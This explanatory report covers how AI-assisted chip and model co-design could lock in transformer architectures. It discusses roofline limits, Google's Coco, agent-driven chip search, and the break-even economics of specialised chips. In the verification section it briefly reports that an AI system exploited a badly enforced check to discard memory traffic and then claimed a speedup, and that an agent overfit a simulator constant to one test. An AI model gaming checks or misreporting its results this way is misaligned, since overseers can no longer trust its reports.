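# How AI-driven hardware co-design could lock in model architectures and affect safety research

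## Chips, model architectures and what lock-in means

Modern AI models are neural networks, and almost all of them run on accelerators, which are chips built mainly for neural-network arithmetic. Examples are the graphics processors (GPUs) that Nvidia sells for AI and the Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) that Google designs. A model's architecture is the pattern of operations it carries out. Its weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that those operations use and that training sets. Chip designers decide which operations to make fast, and model designers prefer operations that existing chips run fast, so each side's choices constrain the other's. Co-design means choosing a chip, its software and its models together so that each fits the others, and AI systems now do part of this work.

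Designing chips and models to fit each other could lock the field into one family of architectures, whether or not it is the best one. This matters for safety research because methods for examining a model's internals, reading its written reasoning, checking what a chip computed and building limits into chips all depend on which models and chips people use.

### What accelerators do well and badly

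Multiplying large matrices suits a chip unusually well because the arithmetic grows faster than the data. Doubling the sides of two square matrices requires fetching four times as many numbers but doing eight times as much arithmetic. *How to Scale Your Model* (Austin, Douglas et al., 2025), an online textbook written at Google DeepMind, credits much of the TPU's early success to this property. A TPU is built around a fixed grid of multiplying cells, 128 by 128 on most generations and 256 by 256 on TPU v6e (see the chapter *How to Think About TPUs*). A matrix smaller than the grid leaves cells idle, which gives model designers a reason to choose layer widths that fill it.

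Keeping data close to where the arithmetic happens also saves energy. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) reports that one fetch from off-chip memory uses 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on the chip.

Accelerators handle irregular memory access inefficiently. If most of a model's weights are zero, the model needs far less arithmetic in principle, but a GPU has trouble skipping zeros that fall in arbitrary places. It can skip them much more easily when they follow a regular pattern, such as two in every group of four.

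Another weakness is branching, where different pieces of data need different treatment. In a TPU, one small control unit directs 2,048 arithmetic units and several matrix units, which saves a great deal of circuitry but makes branching inefficient. Decision trees, which classify things through a series of yes-or-no tests, gain less from parallel chips than neural networks do. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) suggests that trees would be used far more widely if chips had not become massively parallel, which is plausible, though nobody can measure it.

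Long chains of small steps also use chips inefficiently, because thousands of arithmetic units sit idle while each step waits for the one before. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) timed language models of several sizes on an Nvidia B300 GPU. The smallest had a sixteenth as many weights as the largest but generated text only about three times as fast. Extrapolating to a model with no weights still left a delay of about 1.1 milliseconds per token (a word or piece of a word). They infer from the pattern of the measurements that most of this fixed delay comes from layers of software and from stepping a large chip through many small dependent operations, but they did not profile the software. They work for Exstill, a company designing a competing chip, and they acknowledge that hand-tuned software could remove much of the delay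 for a single user.

### The roofline rule

A simple formula captures the balance between arithmetic and data movement. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, proposed it for ordinary processors, and OpenXLA's *Roofline Model Tool* applies the same formula to today's TPUs and GPUs:

attainable speed = min(peak arithmetic speed, operations per byte × memory bandwidth)

Operations per byte is the number of arithmetic operations a program performs for each byte it fetches from main memory. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the memory can deliver each second. The roofline model is named for the shape of its graph of speed against operations per byte, which slopes upward and then goes flat. A program on the slope is memory-bound, so faster arithmetic would not speed it up. A program under the flat part is compute-bound.

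An illustrative chip has a peak speed of 1,000 trillion operations per second and a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second, and is generating text for one user. To produce each token, it must read every weight the model uses. With 8-bit weights, each byte holds one weight, which is used in two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Memory bandwidth therefore limits the chip to 8 trillion operations per second, or 0.8% of its peak. For a model with 8 billion weights, reading the weights takes 2 milliseconds, while the arithmetic would take about 0.016 milliseconds at peak speed.

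Serving many users together (batching) helps because the chip can fetch a weight once and apply it to everyone's next token. With sixteen users, the program performs 32 operations per byte and can run at 12.8% of peak. If we count only the bytes used to fetch weights, the example chip reaches its peak at 125 users. For real chips, How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* derives thresholds of roughly 120 to 300 tokens per step, depending on the chip and number format. These gains depend on users sharing the same weights. If each user needed a different matrix, the chip would stay at about 2 operations per byte however large the batch.

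### The main types of model

Nearly all large language models today are transformers. A transformer is a stack of near-identical layers, each with a feed-forward block and an attention block. The feed-forward block multiplies each token's vector of numbers by large weight matrices, which is the work accelerators do best. Attention carries information between tokens. The model computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from each token. It compares the query with the keys of the tokens so far, then averages their values, weighted by how well the keys match. In symbols, the result is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the number of entries in each key vector and softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that sum to one. Because attention compares tokens with one another, the computation it requires grows with the square of the text's length.

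The system stores old keys and values in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. Attention runs in several parallel copies, or heads, and the size of the cache is 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number. Llama 3 8B's weights take 16 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. Patel and Singh calculate that its cache takes about half a gigabyte at 4,000 tokens and 17.2 gigabytes at 128,000.

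A GPU can read the weights once for a whole batch of users, but it has to read each user's cache separately. Manohararajah and Thangarasa tested a small model on the B300 with conversations of about 16,000 tokens. When they increased the number of users from one to sixteen, total output rose from 445 to 2,346 tokens per second, and each user's wait between tokens rose from 2.15 to 6.35 milliseconds. They calculated that with sixteen users, the cache made up about 30 of the 32 gigabytes the GPU read at each step.

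Model designers have already changed attention to relieve this pressure, and in that sense today's transformer is a product of fitting models to chips. In grouped-query attention, which the Llama and Mistral families use, several query heads share one set of keys and values. DeepSeek's latent attention compresses keys and values into a smaller vector, which shrinks the cache roughly tenfold compared with the original design. Patel and Singh read these changes as driven by hardware, with each one saving memory bandwidth but making the model more complicated.

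A mixture-of-experts model is usually a transformer in which each layer has many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. Mixtral 8×7B, for instance, has 46.7 billion weights and uses 12.9 billion per token. This saves arithmetic, but all the experts must stay in memory. The tokens in a batch also go to different experts, so each expert's weights are used for fewer tokens every time they are fetched from memory.

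State-space models and linear-attention models replace the growing cache with a fixed-size summary that they update with every token, so the computation per token stays the same however long the text gets. But the summary may lose details that a cache would have kept. The obvious way to write the update is as a long chain of small steps, which GPUs handle badly, so designers have had to rework it into blocks of matrix multiplication to train these models quickly.

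A language model answers a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once, using large matrix multiplications much like those in training. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, rereading the weights and the cache at every step. Ma and Patterson (2026) argue in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that GPUs and TPUs suit decode badly and that the mismatch is growing, because from 2012 to 2022 the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs grew 80-fold while their memory bandwidth grew 17-fold. The transformer therefore fits current chips well in training and prefill but rather poorly in decode, where a model with a small fixed state has less to read.

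### A scale of specialisation

Chips differ in how much about the model their designers fix before manufacture.

| Kind of chip | What the designers fix | What users can still change |
|---|---|---|
| General GPU | Programmable cores with added matrix units | Almost any program or architecture, at varying speed |
| TPU | Large matrix units under simple central control | Any architecture that reduces mostly to big, regular matrix operations |
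| Chip for language models only | A balance of memory, arithmetic and wiring suited to generating tokens | Many details of the architecture, and all the weights |
| Hardwired architecture | Some or all of one architecture's operations and dimensions | The weights |
| Hardwired weights | The architecture and the learned numbers of one model | Little beyond settings and small add-ons |

The line between general-purpose and specialized chips is not sharp, since Nvidia has for some years put circuits for transformers into its general-purpose GPUs. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces a progression from chips by Groq and Cerebras that hold weights in on-chip memory, through Etched's transformer chip, to the paper's proposal for encoding the weights in a chip's metal wiring.

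Changing the model costs more for designs further down the table. Exstill's design, which the company has not yet manufactured, fixes one architecture but loads the weights, so a new model of the same shape needs only a training run, while a new architecture needs a new chip. Etched acknowledged in its 2024 announcement that its chips would be useless if state-space models or some other design replaced the transformer. If the weights are hardwired, even retraining requires new chips, and Liu and colleagues estimate that each weight update would cost $44.3 million in their design. Heise's *AI inference cast in silicon* reported that the HC1 chip from the startup Taalas runs only Llama 3.1 8B. Users can still adjust the length of text it handles and, according to Taalas, fine-tune it with small sets of extra weights.

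### The hardware lottery and architecture lock-in

Concern about this kind of specialisation goes back to *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020), an essay by Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google. In her account, a research idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is superior to the alternatives. Her best-known example is neural networks, which made little progress for decades until researchers began using video-game GPUs to train them.

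Hooker argues that specialised chips will make it "increasingly costly" to stray from mainstream ideas. For decades, general-purpose processors improved so fast that a custom chip seldom paid for itself. When that improvement slowed, companies turned to chips designed for particular workloads. Hooker cites figures showing that a new chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop, and the investment made sense only if the use would last more than three years. Chip designers therefore favoured operations with proven commercial demand, above all matrix multiplication. Each new generation of chips speeds up ideas built from those operations and does little for others, which fall further behind even if they run no slower than before.

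*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) extends the warning to generative AI. It says text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage at once and then refines it, might lose out for lack of efficient hardware. This is an odd example, because Ma and Patterson list diffusion as the one recent trend in language models that increases demand only for arithmetic, which chip makers find relatively easy to supply.

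Such a lottery can lead to lasting architecture lock-in, where a rival architecture that would be as good or better on suitable hardware cannot compete because existing chips and software favour the incumbent. Suppose two architectures need the same amount of arithmetic for answers of the same quality, but the incumbent achieves 40% of a chip's peak speed (its utilisation) and the rival 4%. The rival then costs ten times as much to run. This is lock-in if a chip designed for the rival would close the gap, but nobody will pay for one while so few people use the rival. It is not lock-in if the rival would need ten times the computation on any chip anyone could build, because the incumbent is then the better architecture.

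Dependence on one vendor is separate from dependence on one architecture. Patel and Singh cite a projection that Nvidia will hold 70–75% of the accelerator market through the decade, and a customer who wants to leave may spend years rewriting software. But a company that moves all its transformers from Nvidia's GPUs to Google's TPUs has changed vendors without changing its architecture. A monopolist selling fully programmable chips could also leave model designers free to choose their architectures.

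Telling lock-in apart from plain superiority is much harder. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind, writing on the blog Computer Architecture Today, present the argument that deep learning won on merit, because methods that make the best use of more computation tend to prevail and neural networks have repeatedly done so. But they warn against relying on this argument, since chips that favor only matrix multiplication make it hard to see how well other methods could perform. The roofline rule does give the argument some support. Moving data takes time and energy on every chip, so an algorithm that does a lot of arithmetic per byte has an advantage that no redesign entirely removes.

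Austin, Douglas and colleagues, who build AI systems, write from experience that promising architectures "routinely fail", either because they cannot run efficiently at scale or because nobody does the work to make them do so. They do not say how many of the failures would have succeeded on other chips, and Hooker concedes that this counterfactual is hard to model. Claims of lock-in therefore have to rest on indirect evidence, such as how much faster a rival architecture runs once someone writes good software for it.

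## How AI systems help design chips and fit models to them

A company designing an accelerator first forecasts which models its customers will run when the chip is ready, often some years ahead. Its architects simulate many possible chips running those models and choose the main parameters, such as the size of the multiplying grid and the amount of on-chip memory. Engineers then describe the circuit in a hardware language at the register-transfer level (RTL), which specifies what each part does on each clock cycle. They verify that the RTL behaves as intended and use software tools to turn it into a layout of transistors and wires. The company then sends the finished design to the manufacturer, a step called tape-out.

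In work published in 2026, AI systems do part of every step between the forecast and tape-out. Whether this narrows or widens the range of model architectures depends partly on what the AI is allowed to change. If a search treats today's models as fixed, it will find better chips for those models.

### Searching over models and chips together

Write a for a model architecture and h for a chip design. Full co-design is then this problem:

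choose a and h to minimise cost(a, h), subject to quality(a) ≥ target

Cost might be energy, time or money per answer, and quality is how well the architecture performs after training. Chip designers usually solve a narrower problem, in which they fix the architecture at some a₀ and search only over chips:

choose h to minimise cost(a₀, h)

If a₀ meets the quality target, the joint search can't do worse, because a₀ with its best chip is one of the options it covers. It can do much better when a gain requires both sides to change. Suppose that two architectures are equally good and that running them on two chips has these (invented) costs:

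| | Today's chip | New chip |
|---|---|---|
| Today's architecture | 10 | 11 |
| New architecture | 12 | 5 |

If a chip team designs for today's architecture and a model team designs for today's chip, neither has a reason to change its own design, even though changing both would halve their combined cost. This is a small example of architecture lock-in. A joint search over chips and architectures would find the cheaper combination.

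Google researchers published two early automated searches in 2021. NAHAS varied both small image-recognition networks (a) and the settings of a chip for phones and similar devices (h). FAST kept the networks fixed and varied the chip, the scheduling of work on it and parts of the compiler, which translates a model into instructions for the chip.

Joint search is much harder for large language models. A simulator can estimate cost(a, h) without anyone building the chip, but finding quality(a) requires training the model, or at least a smaller stand-in. Also, few organisations control both the model and the chip. Google does, and so does OpenAI with its Jalapeño chip, but most chip companies have to design for models that other people train. Probably for these reasons, the automated searches of 2026 mostly keep the architecture fixed and vary the chip and its software.

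Ding and Shang (2026), in *Learning to Formulate*, measured the gains from that more limited kind of joint search. They simulated a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on variants of Ventus, an open-source GPU design, and counted clock cycles relative to a reference chip and program. They simulated shorter prompts and extrapolated to longer ones. In the worst case across several prompt lengths and both phases of generation, changing only the software reduced the count to 93.4% of the reference, changing only the chip reduced it to 45.4%, and changing both reduced it to 42.8%. Nearly all the gain therefore came from the chip, and the joint search used about 6% fewer cycles than changing the chip alone.

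A second experiment in the same paper shows more clearly what separate searches miss. Programs that multiply matrices work through them in blocks, and a 64-by-64 block needed more registers, the small, fast storage next to the arithmetic units, than the reference chip could comfortably supply. The large block ran slower than smaller ones on that chip, so nobody tuning only the software would pick it. Adding registers alone also looked wasteful, because the existing programs couldn't use them. When Ding and Shang let the block size, registers and cache change together, the best design used the large block and ran 2.93 times as fast as this experiment's reference. They chose which options could change together, and they don't claim that the AI agent would have found the combination unaided.

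### Simulating future chips: Google's Coco

Most architects compare candidate chips by simulation, and a large company produces more results than its experts can easily read. *Coco* (Kushnir, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI system Google built for this problem. Google refreshes its chip specifications and its assumptions about models every quarter, and a candidate's projected advantage over its predecessor can then shift by tens of percent. Working out why can take a senior architect hours or days. Wrong decisions are expensive because each generation of data-centre chips commits billions of dollars years before anyone uses it.

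Coco has four layers. The bottom layer is a database that automatically stores every simulation run in a common format. Coco fetches every number it gives with a database query that an architect can inspect, which guards against the model making numbers up. The second layer is a library of small tools, such as one that retrieves the breakdown of a single simulated run.

The third layer consists of AI agents that carry out recurring analyses. The most important one compares two chips under matched conditions. Suppose the best setup spreads a model's experts over 64 chips on one system but only 16 on another. An architect will want to know why the second system didn't use 64 as well. Usually the 64-chip setup has already been simulated, but it was slower, so it doesn't appear among the best results. The agent finds that run and reports what slowed it down. Several agents can work on different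 latency targets at once, while others check their analysis.

The top layer is an interface with charts and a chat panel. The agents automatically receive information about which chart the architect is viewing, so the architect can ask questions like "why does this point have poor utilisation?" without further explanation.

TPU architects use Coco daily to analyse how chips serve models, and Google is extending it to training. Google aims to halve the time needed to set up simulations and to draw conclusions from them. Kushnir and colleagues report no measurements of progress, and they base their account of the benefits on early experience inside the company.

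Researchers used Coco to compare Google's Ironwood TPU with its successor for inference, the TPU 8i, which triples on-chip memory from 128 to 384 megabytes. In the simulations, the extra memory specifically helped mixture-of-experts models with fewer than 64 experts, and only under a latency limit of less than two seconds. At a certain batch size, the expert weights of those models just fitted into the larger memory, so the chip no longer had to wait to fetch them again from main memory. The benefit faded with more experts or a looser time limit.

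The number of experts in a layer affects whether they fit in the chips' memory. Suppose a system divides each layer's experts evenly among eight chips, and each expert takes 50 megabytes. With 48 experts, each chip has to hold 300 megabytes, which fits in 384 megabytes of memory but not in 128. With 96 experts, each chip has to hold 600 megabytes, which fits in neither.

A chip design choice can therefore favor particular model shapes. Unlike Ironwood, the TPU 8i gives a team designing a model for fast responses a reason to use fewer than 64 experts. If many teams did so, Google's next forecast would contain more models of that shape, and its chip architects would have more reason to design for them. Nobody has shown that this loop is operating, and Kushnir and colleagues don't credit Coco's analysis with changing the chip or any model.

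The TPU 8i's new network layout, called Boardfly, may have the opposite effect on model design. Coco compared it with Ironwood's layout for mixture-of-experts models spread over many chips. With Boardfly, the simulated system spent less of its time waiting for data to travel between chips, and arithmetic became the bottleneck. That makes it easier to serve models with many experts. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a current model that Ding and Shang used in another test, has 256 experts in each layer. The chip's overall effect on model design is therefore hard to predict from the memory result alone.

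### Choosing a chip's parameters

Coco helps people compare chips, but an AI agent can also choose a chip's design parameters itself. In *SparseCraft*, Samartha, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 configure Gemmini, an open-source accelerator design. The main workload was a neural-network layer whose weights were mostly zero. Even after skipping the blocks that were entirely zero, the standard design performed about 8.4 million multiplications, but only 524,288 of them were useful.

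The system is a closed loop, meaning that the agent receives the measured results of each design before it proposes the next. It can change the chip's settings, its memories and the program it runs. Software that the agent cannot edit then builds the design, simulates it cycle by cycle, compares every output with the correct answer and estimates the chip's area and clock speed.

Within 15 evaluations, the agent's designs scored 2.07 and 2.14 times as high as the best configuration the researchers had prepared from published practice, on a measure combining energy, time and area. Three conventional search methods, given the same number of evaluations, all scored below that configuration. This comparison is somewhat unfair because the agent's prompts included hints about which changes help. Each result also comes from a single run. Still, the runs were cheap, at $7 to $8 each for the language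 model, and each design took about 20 minutes.

The agent changed only settings of the existing design and options in its program, without inventing any new circuits. Much of the gain came from shrinking or removing parts of the design. The agent cut the memories to the size the workload needed and removed the unit for normalisation, a rescaling operation that this layer never uses. Transformers normalise their data in every layer, so they would need another way to do it on such a chip.

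Samartha and colleagues then tested the designs on workloads they hadn't been tuned for. On a layer from BERT, an older language model, the two designs delivered only 1.16 and 1.18 times the standard chip's performance per watt, while the expert configuration delivered 3.44 times. Another design, tuned for a graph of votes on Wikipedia, couldn't run the other workloads because its memory was too small. A fresh search on the BERT layer found a design that delivered 4.43 times the standard chip's performance per watt. Repeating the search takes hours, but a company that has already made the first chip would have to make another to benefit.

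AI agents can also choose between designs for whole systems. In *ArchAgent*, Emani and Manjusha (2026) had a language model combine existing chips and networks into a computing centre with a one-megawatt power budget, and scored each proposal with a fixed set of formulas. The agent needed 18 evaluations to pass the final score of hill climbing, a simple method that keeps making small improvements. Hill climbing reached 1.65 times the score of a reference system built entirely from Nvidia H100 GPUs, and the agent's best design reached 1.93 times. Part of this gain came from choosing newer chips. The results also depended on the language model, and with a different one the same setup averaged 0.87 times the reference score.

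### Errors in the cost model

An automated search needs an accurate way to score its designs. Detailed simulation is slow, so many searches use a cost model, a set of formulas that estimates speed or energy. Ding and Shang report a study in which the cost model was badly wrong. They ran nine optimisations over 27 chip parameters and two families of programs, and each time the solver proved that it had found the best design according to the cost model. The model predicted that these designs would need about 0.333 of the reference's clock cycles, a threefold speedup, but full simulation gave 0.791 to 0.899, a speedup of only 11% to 26%.

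The solver found the best design according to the cost model, but the cost model was inaccurate and even ranked some designs in the wrong order. When processing prompts, the design from the joint search took 0.899 times as many cycles as the reference, while a design that changed only the chip took 0.791 times as many. Any search of this kind should be expected to choose designs that perform somewhat worse than predicted, since a design can look best either by being good or by being overrated by the cost model. A larger search has more chances to find designs that the cost model overrates.

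Detailed measurements can show that even well-known techniques fail. Switching off a multiplier when one of its inputs is zero is meant to save energy, but when Samartha and colleagues simulated the individual logic gates, doing so raised the energy each processing element used per cycle by 22.6% on their main workload.

Ding and Shang also tested the chip designs they had selected for Qwen2.5-0.5B on two other small language models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. Those models took 3.07 to 5.60 times their baseline number of cycles. Part of the slowdown may come from the inaccurate cost model that helped select the designs, and nobody has manufactured the chips. But all three models are transformers, so the result suggests that a chip specialised for one transformer may run others poorly.

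AI can help make simulators more accurate. Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026) used *CHIA*, an open-source framework from Berkeley for building closed design loops, to have an agent rewrite a fast simulator to match a processor's RTL. After 202 rounds, 10.5 days and about $2,400, the simulator's cycle counts were within 3% of the RTL's on 36 small test programs. The average error was under 7% on programs the agent had never seen. In one round, the agent tuned a constant to fit a single test program, which made the simulator much less accurate on one of the unseen programs.

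### Writing and checking the circuit

Language models write software well, and RTL is also a kind of code. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) report that an agent from their company, Verkor, turned a 219-word requirements document into a complete processor design in 12 hours without human help. The layout was ready for tape-out, with a clock speed of 1.48 gigahertz. They compare its performance to that of an Intel Celeron laptop chip from 2011.

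The processor uses RISC-V, an open standard with many published designs. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) acknowledges that some of those designs may have been in the language models' training data, which would have made the task easier. It also lists weaknesses of the first version, including poor reasoning about architecture and a need for very precise specifications. The second version took about 80 hours to design an accelerator for TurboQuant, an algorithm that compresses the KV cache. This example is more relevant to lock-in because the agent designed hardware for a specific technique used in running language models, whereas the first version designed a general-purpose processor.

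*HSCO-Bench* (Tsai, Chiu et al., 2026) tested a longer chain of tasks. An agent received an ordinary program and had to decide which part to speed up, design an accelerator for it, connect the accelerator to a processor and change the program to use it. The researchers ran the resulting designs on an FPGA, a chip that designers can rewire after manufacture and often use for prototypes.

Across ten applications, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working system 70% of the time and GPT-5.4 50% of the time. Three other models almost always failed. Counting each failure as no speedup, the average speedup over the processor alone was 2.32x for Opus and 1.92x for GPT-5.4, and the best single result was 16.22x. These models date from early 2026 and newer ones have replaced them, so the success rates are probably out of date.

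The designs the agents chose may be more informative. The two successful models nearly always built a single accelerator, typically a matrix multiplier, and never used more than an extra 23.67% of the FPGA's resources. Hooker described the same preference for matrix multiplication in human designers, but this is only weak evidence that the models are biased, because eight of the ten applications were neural networks, for which a matrix multiplier is a sensible choice. Opus built a circuit based on sorting for an image-processing task, but it made the program only 8% faster.

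Once AI can write RTL quickly, checking it becomes the slow part. Cui and colleagues asked an agent to add new instructions to an open-source processor. People supplied a trusted reference program that defines the correct behaviour, and the agent wrote the RTL. Separate software, which the agent could not access, compared the RTL with the reference program on many random tests. This isolation matters because in an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, an AI system exploited a badly enforced check to discard memory traffic and then reported a speedup.

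With one set of new instructions, the processor ran a standard suite of programs 5.6% faster and completed all 25 trillion of the suite's instructions successfully. Using the language model cost about $24. Comparing the circuit with the reference took half to two-thirds of the machine time in these experiments, and Cui and colleagues conclude that evaluation and verification are now the bottleneck. Such tests are good at finding accidental errors but less reliable for finding deliberately hidden logic.

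Layout adds a difficulty because a circuit's speed depends on the manufacturing process. In another loop, an agent rewrote parts of a processor to shorten its slowest path, which limits the clock speed. The agent raised the clock speed from about 47 to 95 megahertz on an open 130-nanometre process, for $202 in model costs. Cui and colleagues also tested each version on a commercial 16-nanometre process, where the agent's first change improved the slowest path by about 70% and none of the later changes helped.

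The researchers kept the 16-nanometre results from the agent because the manufacturer's data is confidential and they couldn't send it to a public AI model. A company that runs strong models on its own computers could avoid this problem. Large companies have both the models and the manufacturing data, so AI-driven design may help them more than it helps small companies.

### Redwood

The startup Architect Labs announced in August 2026 that its AI system had designed an entire AI accelerator, called Redwood. Two human architects wrote the specification. In under two weeks, the system produced the RTL, the tests, the firmware and drivers, and the kernels that run models on the chip. Redwood is meant for robots, drones and other devices with limited power. A small version runs Llama and Qwen models on an FPGA at 250 megahertz.

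The company reports that Redwood has 1.75 times the throughput of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for similar devices, at 1.9 times lower power, or about 3.4 times the performance per watt. Only the Jetson figures were measured on a manufactured chip. Buntz (2026) points out in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano* that the Redwood figures are a projection from the FPGA to a Samsung 8-nanometre process. Peddie likewise calls it "a prototype and a projection" in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*. Such projections have to estimate the clock speed and power of a chip that doesn't exist, and the 16-nanometre result from Berkeley shows how poorly gains can carry over from one process to another.

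The working FPGA is stronger evidence, since it shows that the circuit and its software can run real models. Architect Labs also says that every block passed 95% coverage and that the first version it put on the FPGA had no bugs. Coverage is the share of the code and listed functions that the tests exercised, so a high figure doesn't rule out errors in unusual combinations of events.

The claim about redesign speed may matter most for lock-in. The company says that after a specification change, its system can regenerate the hardware, verify it again and load it onto the FPGA in under 48 hours, apart from some slow full-chip tests. If that holds for larger chips, designing hardware for an unusual architecture could become much cheaper. But manufacturing would still take as long and cost as much as before, and the architecture would still need customers.

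### What people still decide

People still set the problems these systems solve. The architects at Architect Labs wrote Redwood's specification, and the Berkeley researchers supplied the definition of correct behaviour. Google's architects use Coco's reports to make their own decisions, although Coco's developers hope that a language model will eventually explore new chip designs by itself. Coco, SparseCraft and ArchAgent also take their workloads as given, so people still have to forecast what users will want to run, which is the first step in chip design.

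The choice of objective can change which chip design is best. In one of Ding and Shang's experiments, the design that best balanced prefill and decode was 2.93 times as fast as the reference in its worst case. A design aimed only at decode was 3.58 times as fast at that phase, but gave up speed in prefill. Which design is better depends on how much each phase matters. Emani and Manjusha made a similar choice, giving AI training 25% of the weight in their score, AI serving 30% and four scientific-computing tasks the other 45%. A company that mainly serves chatbots would choose other weights and might well get a different system.

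The list of workloads matters even more for the range of architectures. Ding and Shang score a chip by its worst result across all the workloads on the list:

score(h) = the largest value of time(w, h) / reference time(w), over every workload w on the list

The search looks for the lowest score. If the list contains a state-space model, a chip that runs it badly gets a high score, even if it runs transformers fast. If the list contains only transformers, the chip's speed on a state-space model doesn't affect the score, and the search will remove any circuit that only the state-space model would have used.

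## How an efficiency advantage becomes lock-in

An architecture that runs badly on existing chips can still win if it needs much less arithmetic. How much less depends on its utilisation:

time per answer = arithmetic per answer / (peak speed × utilisation)

Suppose, for illustration, that the incumbent architecture reaches 60% utilisation and a rival reaches 20%. To avoid costing more to run, the rival has to match the incumbent's quality with at most a third of the incumbent's arithmetic. A new chip that doubled the incumbent's speed and left the rival's unchanged would lower that limit to a sixth, while a chip that sped up both equally would leave it at a third.

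Better software can make it easier for the rival to compete. If engineers raise the rival's utilisation to 40%, it can compete on the original chip as long as it needs less than two-thirds of the incumbent's arithmetic. They have less to gain by tuning the incumbent, because utilisation can't exceed 100%. When memory bandwidth sets the limit, as it often does in text generation, the number of bytes moved matters more than the amount of arithmetic, but the same kind of comparison applies.

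A high hurdle for a rival architecture does not by itself create lock-in, because someone might build a chip for that architecture. Whether anyone does depends on what the chip would cost and how much its users would save.

### When a special chip pays

Let V be what a company would spend on running a workload on general chips over the special chip's useful life. Let N be the one-off cost of designing the special chip, and s the factor by which it cuts the cost of the work. The company would pay V/s + N instead of V, so the special chip pays when

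V > N / (1 − 1/s)

If the chip cuts costs by a factor of 1.5, spending V has to exceed three times the design cost N. To use illustrative figures, a $500 million design cost needs more than $1.5 billion of spending to justify it, and a $50 million design cost needs more than $150 million. Peng (2025), in *Methodologies and Architectures for AI Inference Hardware*, puts the one-off cost of a language-model chip on a 7-nanometre process at about $35 million, including labour, design software and server design. Peng argues that even $100 million would be worth paying, because running a popular chatbot can cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars a year.

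*Moonwalk* (Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) uses a simple version of this test, the two-for-two rule. A special chip at least breaks even if the computation costs more than twice N and the chip more than halves that cost. According to the paper, most accelerators in the academic literature exceed the second requirement by several orders of magnitude, so the one-off cost usually decides whether a chip is feasible. Once a chip cuts costs tenfold, the break-even point is 1.11 times N, and further gains barely lower it. Near s = 1, small differences in s change the break-even point a great deal, and at s = 1.1 it is 11 times N.

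Transformers already run fairly well on GPUs, so a chip designed for them may offer only a limited improvement. A rival architecture that runs badly on GPUs could gain far more from its own chip. But few people use such an architecture because it is expensive to run on existing chips, so there is little spending to justify developing a better one.

### How fast the general chips improve

The formula leaves out that general chips keep improving, and that the buyer of a special chip gives up those improvements. In *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, Thompson and Spanuth (2018) treat the pace of this improvement as the main reason markets stay with general-purpose chips or leave them. They report that chips' performance per dollar improved by 48% a year from 2000 to 2004, but by less than 10% a year after 2008. If a special chip started out with twice the performance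 per dollar, general chips would catch up in under two years at 48% a year, but would need more than seven years at 10%.

Thompson and Spanuth compare processors to electric motors. Around 1917, a sewing machine with a built-in motor cost $35, and the Hamilton-Beach Company sold an $11.50 motor that could drive various household appliances. Thompson and Spanuth argue that such universal motors might have persisted if they had improved as quickly as processors later did. The motors improved more slowly, and manufacturers went on to build different ones for different appliances.

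Thompson and Spanuth expect applications with enough demand to move to a "fast lane" of customised chips. The rest would stay in a "slow lane" of general-purpose chips, which would improve more and more slowly because the customers who left would no longer help pay to develop them.

The general chips in this account are ordinary processors, and deep learning is one of the applications that moved off them. For most model designers today, the general option is the GPU, which has improved quickly. By Ma and Patterson's figures, its arithmetic speed grew about 55% a year from 2012 to 2022, and its memory bandwidth about 33%. These are gains per chip and may overstate the gain per dollar. At 33% a year, GPUs would erase a special chip's twofold lead in bandwidth in about two and a half years, which makes such a chip risky for any architecture. But a rival architecture that can't use most of the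 GPU's new arithmetic speed gains less from each new GPU, somewhat like the applications that stayed on ordinary processors.

### Cheaper design pushes both ways

AI-driven design lowers N. The table shows how large s must be for a specialized chip to break even at two hypothetical design costs and four hypothetical spending levels.

| Spending on general chips | Design cost of $500 million | Design cost of $50 million |
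|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1.05 | 1.005 |
| $1 billion | 2 | 1.05 |
| $200 million | Never pays | 1.33 |
| $20 million | Never pays | Never pays |

A specialized chip was already worth designing for the dominant architecture (top row). Cheaper design makes even smaller gains worth pursuing, so a company might order separate chips for prefill and decode, or a chip for a single model. A specialized chip also becomes worth designing for a minor architecture (third row), but still not for the smallest one.

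*From LLM to Silicon* (2026) shows how far specialisation might go. It used an automated search based on reinforcement learning to design a chip for Llama 3.1 8B, with on-chip read-only memory instead of off-chip memory. The estimated speed is 29,809 tokens per second for one user at 51 watts, compared with 16,960 tokens at 250 watts for Taalas's HC1 and 230 tokens at 700 watts for an Nvidia H200. The new chip's figures come from formulas for a 3-nanometre process, and nobody has measured them on silicon. The comparison also favours the specialised chips because it sets one user's tokens against the GPU's full power, and a GPU can serve many users at once.

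Designing for one model may gain much less when the alternative is a good chip for language models in general. In Peng's simulations, running a model on a chip optimised for a different model cost 1.1 to 1.5 times as much per token as running it on its own chip. Running it on a chip optimised for several models cost 1.16 times as much on average. A company that replaced this shared chip with one for a single model would recover the design cost only if it would otherwise spend about seven times that cost on running the model, or roughly $250 million at Peng's estimate of the design cost. The largest services spend more than that. The models Peng tested differed in size, and a model with a different pattern of operations could cost much more to run on a chip that wasn't designed for it.

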